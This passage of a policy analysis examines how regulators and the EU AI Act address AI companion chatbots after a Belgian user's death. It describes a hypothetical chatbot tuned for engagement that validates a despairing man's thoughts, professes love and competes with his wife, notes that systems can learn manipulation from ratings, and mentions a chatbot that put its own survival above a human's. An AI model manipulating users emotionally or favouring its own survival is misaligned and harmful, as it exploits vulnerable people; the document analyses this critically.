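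The Garante next investigated Character.AI, a much larger app on which users also create and share characters. Digital Policy Alert records that the Garante began its inquiry on 7 November 2024 (*Data Protection Authority opened investigation into Character Technologies*) and fined the company €158,000 on 3 July 2026 (*Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures*). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's report on the decision, *AI*, mentions poor information for users, weak protection of minors and a late impact assessment. The Belgian complaint centred on the duty to carry out that assessment, so a regulator has now penalised a companion app for neglecting it. But the fine was about 3% of Replika's, and it came 20 months after the inquiry began.

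### Did regulators settle for patches?

Dewitte complained in 2023 that regulators were concentrating on "superficial issues that one-off patches can allegedly solve". After the Italian block, Replika suspended erotic role-play and then brought it back for paying users. Dewitte dismissed the new age checks on Replika and ChatGPT as cosmetic. He wanted authorities to use the GDPR's rules on risk to force deeper changes in how companies design and run such products.

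The later Italian decisions partly address his point, since they covered safeguards and impact assessments, but much of the remedy still concerns age. Mancino (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele*, sums up the Character.AI decision by saying that asking users their age is not enough. Better age checks are worth having, but they would not have protected an adult like Pierre.

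Regulators have reason to prefer such fixes, because an official can check a privacy notice or a sign-up page in an afternoon. Finding out whether an app makes people dependent takes months of conversations and some expertise in psychology. The Safe AI Companion Collective conceded that authorities were short of staff and money. To save both, it suggested demanding each company's impact assessment and requiring a proper one if it was missing or poor. If serious risks remained, the company would have to formally consult the authority. This seems the best use of the GDPR here, but a company could write a thorough assessment and still choose the replies that keep people talking.

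In its analysis, the collective also calls for bans on companion apps that blatantly break the law, following Italy's example. That is hard to reconcile with Dewitte's view that Italy's block had changed little, unless a ban lasts until the company has dealt with the risks.

Consent protects users even less. The collective argued that companies could not easily justify using people's chats to improve their models, partly because none offered a way to refuse. But a user who refused would still receive replies from a model tuned on everyone else's conversations. Strict privacy rules can also hinder safety. The collective read the law as requiring explicit consent even to store sensitive information for safety checks, and a system that detects when a user is suicidal has to process that kind of information.

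In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal notices to Chai and three other companies about their practices from July to September. It asked what happens when a user mentions self-harm, which data protection law addresses only indirectly. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in 2026, concludes that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages, two and a half years after the company had announced its help text in response to the Belgian case. Chai also took no action against users below its minimum age. It had the equivalent of 6.5 people working on safety, some of them engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it.

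Chai's answers were more favourable on self-harm. It told eSafety that when a message suggested an intention to self-harm, a different model took over and offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety ran no technical tests, so its findings do not establish what users saw. But they support Dewitte's suspicion of quick fixes, since a measure that Chai had presented as urgent in 2023 was still in doubt in 2025.

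Chai made one larger change in Australia, where it began requiring a paid subscription to chat on 8 March 2026. New codes on material unsuitable for children came fully into force the next day, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. The timing suggests that a specific rule with a large fine influenced the company more than general duties had. The subscription requirement may keep many children out, but an adult in Pierre's position could still subscribe.

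## Did the letter change the EU AI Act?

The letter contained three complaints about the draft AI Act. The version the EU adopted in 2024 partly addressed one of them and did not address the other two. There is little evidence that the letter caused the improvement.

All three concerned the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not class chatbots as high-risk systems and only required their providers to tell users that they were dealing with a machine. The proposal would have banned some manipulation, but only if it led to "physical or mental harm". The five called such harm "by no means easy to prove" in the English text that Giovanni Biscuolo quoted to Tafani.

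### How the text changed

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both had to agree on the AI Act. The Council adopted its position on the draft in December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The two then negotiated the final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

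| Complaint | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are not high-risk | Not on the list | Not on the list, but new duties for makers of "foundation models" | Not on the list, but new duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| Providers only have to disclose | Tell users that they face an AI system | The same, with more detail | The same, unless it is obvious |
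| The ban requires harm that is hard to prove | "Subliminal techniques"; "physical or psychological harm" | Adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"; "significant harm" | Keeps Parliament's techniques and "significant harm" |

Annex III of the adopted Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, but not companionship. Alzheimer Europe's *European Parliament adopts negotiating position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reports that Parliament had added systems for influencing voters and the recommender systems of large social media platforms to the list. But Parliament deliberately left out chatbots. In the debate before the vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Svenja Hahn explained for the liberal Renew group that Parliament had chosen quality standards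 for systems like ChatGPT over bans or a high-risk label.

The European Parliament also voted to make the list easier to extend. Under the 2021 draft, the Commission could add a new use only if it belonged to one of the eight fields already listed. Parliament's version deleted that condition, so the Commission could have added companion chatbots if the risk was serious enough. The adopted Act restored the condition, so adding companion chatbots as a field of their own now requires new legislation.

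A few chatbots are high-risk for other reasons, such as being medical devices that need an outside assessment, but an app sold as a friend is unlikely to be a medical device. The Act also lists emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but defines them by their use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This definition excludes a program that detects despair from a user's messages.

The duty to disclose, now in Article 50, barely changed. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. It may well be obvious on an app that advertises AI friends, in which case the company doesn't have to show a notice.

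The ban on manipulation changed most. The Commission had proposed to prohibit "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. Users read a chatbot's messages consciously, so this would hardly have applied to Chai. Parliament added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and extended the ban to systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if nobody intended this. Article 5(1)(a) of the adopted Act includes both changes.

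However, the Act kept the harm requirement, which the five had complained about. Their complaint was slightly overstated, since the 2021 draft already covered manipulation that was only likely to cause harm. The adopted ban covers manipulation that causes, or is "reasonably likely" to cause, "significant harm". This includes financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm, but the threshold is higher than the draft's. The five had warned that emotional manipulation also takes subtler forms, many of which will not meet that threshold.

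A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), protects vulnerable people. The Commission's draft covered groups vulnerable because of age or disability. Parliament wanted to protect individuals too, and to include a person's "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities. The adopted Act protects individuals, but only if they are vulnerable "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Parliament's version might have covered an anxious, isolated man like Pierre, but the final version would cover him only if his condition amounted to a disability.

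The letter's demand for better public education about AI had a similar outcome. Parliament voted for an article requiring the EU and its member states to promote such education, but Article 4 of the adopted Act is about the knowledge of companies' own staff.

### Would the ban cover six weeks of deepening despair?

Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every day for six weeks. It agrees with his darkest thoughts, tells him it loves him and competes with his wife for his affection. He becomes more desperate and withdraws from his family. The company selected the chatbot's replies for how well they kept people writing, without ever meaning to hurt him.

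The best guide to such a case is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in its overview, *Prohibited practices*. They divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which a case must meet. The first, that someone sells or uses an AI system, is met here. A hobbyist who designed the chatbot's personality purely for private use would have no duties under the Act, but the company still would.

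The second condition is a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission counts a technique as manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Nobody has to intend this, since a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or because manipulation leads to good ratings. The ban can apply even though the man knows he is talking to a machine, because it covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. This is close to what the letter meant by emotional manipulation.

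The company's best defence would be to argue that its chatbot was merely engaging. The Commission's examples of lawful products include a companion whose human-like features increase engagement, provided it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban also excludes manipulative behaviour that is only "incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Steady agreement with a gloomy user might count as incidental, but declarations of love and jealousy from a model tuned to keep people writing are harder to explain that way.

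The third condition is that the technique substantially reduces the man's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads him to do something he would not otherwise have done. This wording fits slow harm poorly, because his despair could grow over six weeks without his making any single decision. The Commission interprets it broadly. It includes effects on what people believe, mentions addiction-like behaviour, and does not require the effects to have fully materialised. Authorities would normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react. They may consider the particular person instead when the manipulation is highly personalised, which fits an AI companion that adapts to what its user tells it.

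The last condition is significant harm. The Commission notes that psychological harm can accumulate without being apparent at first. Its example, similar to the Belgian case, is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may lead to suicidal behaviour.

There must also be a plausible link between the technique, the user's behaviour and the harm. A provider is not responsible for outside causes it could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life that make him depressed. Chai could have argued this about Pierre, who was troubled long before he found the app. But the Commission limits the exception to unknown causes outside the user's interactions with the system. If a user tells the chatbot about his despair every evening, that despair is part of those interactions, and a company that sells chatbot companions to millions of people can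 foresee that some will do this.

The ban therefore probably covers the chatbot in this example, if investigators can obtain the full logs and establish how the company tuned the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot had only agreed with the man, the case would be much weaker. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people would probably not help the man, since the Commission does not count loneliness as a social or economic situation.

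### A ban without checks in advance

Krook (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Antwerp, doubts in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act will prevent this kind of harm. He accepts that it covers harm that builds up over time, but argues that a chatbot can reinforce someone's low mood over weeks, months or years through conversations that each seem insignificant. He is mainly concerned with therapeutic chatbots and people who are already ill. He considers disclosure inadequate, a view also expressed in the letter.

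The Commission's guidelines partly address this by recognising slow psychological harm, but they do not solve the problem of prevention. The Commission expects providers to build safeguards into their chatbots before release, but no authority has to approve a companion chatbot first. An authority usually learns of a problem after someone has suffered, and a single message from the logs might not alarm anyone. High-risk status would have obliged the company to deal with the risks before selling the chatbot. The letter's first complaint was therefore the most important, and a broader ban does not resolve it.

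Instead of high-risk status, Parliament wanted to require the makers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before release. Dewitte pointed out in 2023 that this did not cover companies that adapt such models afterwards. Chai was one such company, having tuned another group's model. The adopted Act left an even larger gap, because only the makers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, must assess and reduce such risks.

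Other legal scholars have broader objections. *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability*, a peer-reviewed article on manipulative AI, argues that imprecise definitions and gaps in the Act weaken the ban. In *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a University of Ottawa law dissertation, Boine (2025) attributes the shortcomings of AI regulation to the beliefs behind legal norms. The disclosure duty seems to depend on one such belief, that people who know the facts can protect themselves.

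### Did the letter cause the improvement?

Parliament voted to extend the ban beyond subliminal techniques eleven weeks after the letter appeared, so the letter could have influenced the vote. But others had asked for this change earlier and more precisely.

Cohen (2023) had criticised the draft in February, in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*. She argued that manipulative AI was dangerous because it was increasingly able to find and exploit individuals' weaknesses, which a ban on subliminal messages did not address. She also objected that the draft treated only certain groups as vulnerable and relied too much on transparency.

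Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2023) made similar points on 21 March, eight days before the letter, in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*. Their first recommendation was that the Act should cover "non-subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour". They also wanted it to protect people whose psychological traits a company had measured and exploited, and Parliament then proposed a similar protection. They noted that critics had already called for a broader term than "subliminal techniques".

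Parts of the Act's final wording predate the letter. The Council's text of December 2022 already covered systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, harm that is "reasonably likely", and people in a specific social or economic situation. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the drafts, shows that the Council's text also defined general-purpose AI, so the EU had begun to deal with such systems before the letter appeared.

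The changes were also the opposite of what one would expect if legislators had been working from the letter. The five had objected that the ban required proof of harm, but Parliament widened the list of techniques and raised the harm threshold. They had also objected that chatbots were not classed as high-risk, and Parliament deliberately left that unchanged.

The debate of 13 June also shows no sign of the letter's influence. The two members who had steered the Act through Parliament and the two commissioners did not mention the letter or the Belgian death in their opening speeches, and neither did the first speaker for any political group. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members in charge, said generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". Members were clearly willing to use open letters and alarming chatbots as arguments. Francesca Donato cited a different letter, the pause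 letter, and Milan Uhrík told a story about a Microsoft chatbot that had put its own survival above a human's.

The strongest link between the case and the Act is Mathieu Michel, the state secretary who had met the family and set up a working group on the draft. He spoke for the Council's Belgian presidency when ministers gave the Act their final approval in May 2024, but negotiators had agreed on the main points in December 2023, under the Spanish presidency. A proposal from his working group that reappeared in Belgium's negotiating position would be evidence of influence, as would an amendment or a parliamentary question that cited the letter.

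The European Commission's later guidelines give an example of a companion app that closely resembles the Belgian case. The Commission cites a 2024 study of harmful behaviour by companion chatbots as its reference for that example, so the resemblance does not show that the letter influenced the guidelines.

The letter may well have added to the sense of urgency in the spring of 2023, but ChatGPT was creating plenty of urgency by itself. The Act would probably have contained the same ban without the letter.

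### The law since 2024

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duty to disclose since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems in its Digital Omnibus package. A delay makes little difference to companion chatbots because most of them are not high-risk.

The Act also makes it easier to complain. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules can go to the national market surveillance authority. Dewitte and De Ketelaere's standing to complain might have been questioned under data protection law, but that would be less likely under this rule.

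The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that companies with the most powerful models agree to assess if they sign. But the code mainly addresses attempts to sway large populations or important decision-makers, rather than a private conversation that goes wrong over six weeks. A small company that adapts someone else's model will also rarely fall under the code.

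The Commission has also consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative design in consumer products. In its response, the think tank CFG argued that the vast majority of consumer AI falls outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. A consumer law could fill part of that gap because it could restrict designs such as guilt-inducing farewells without proof of significant harm.

The new Product Liability Directive comes closest to addressing the complaint that harm is hard to prove. It treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. The directive applies only to products placed on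 the market after 9 December 2026, so Pierre's family cannot use it.
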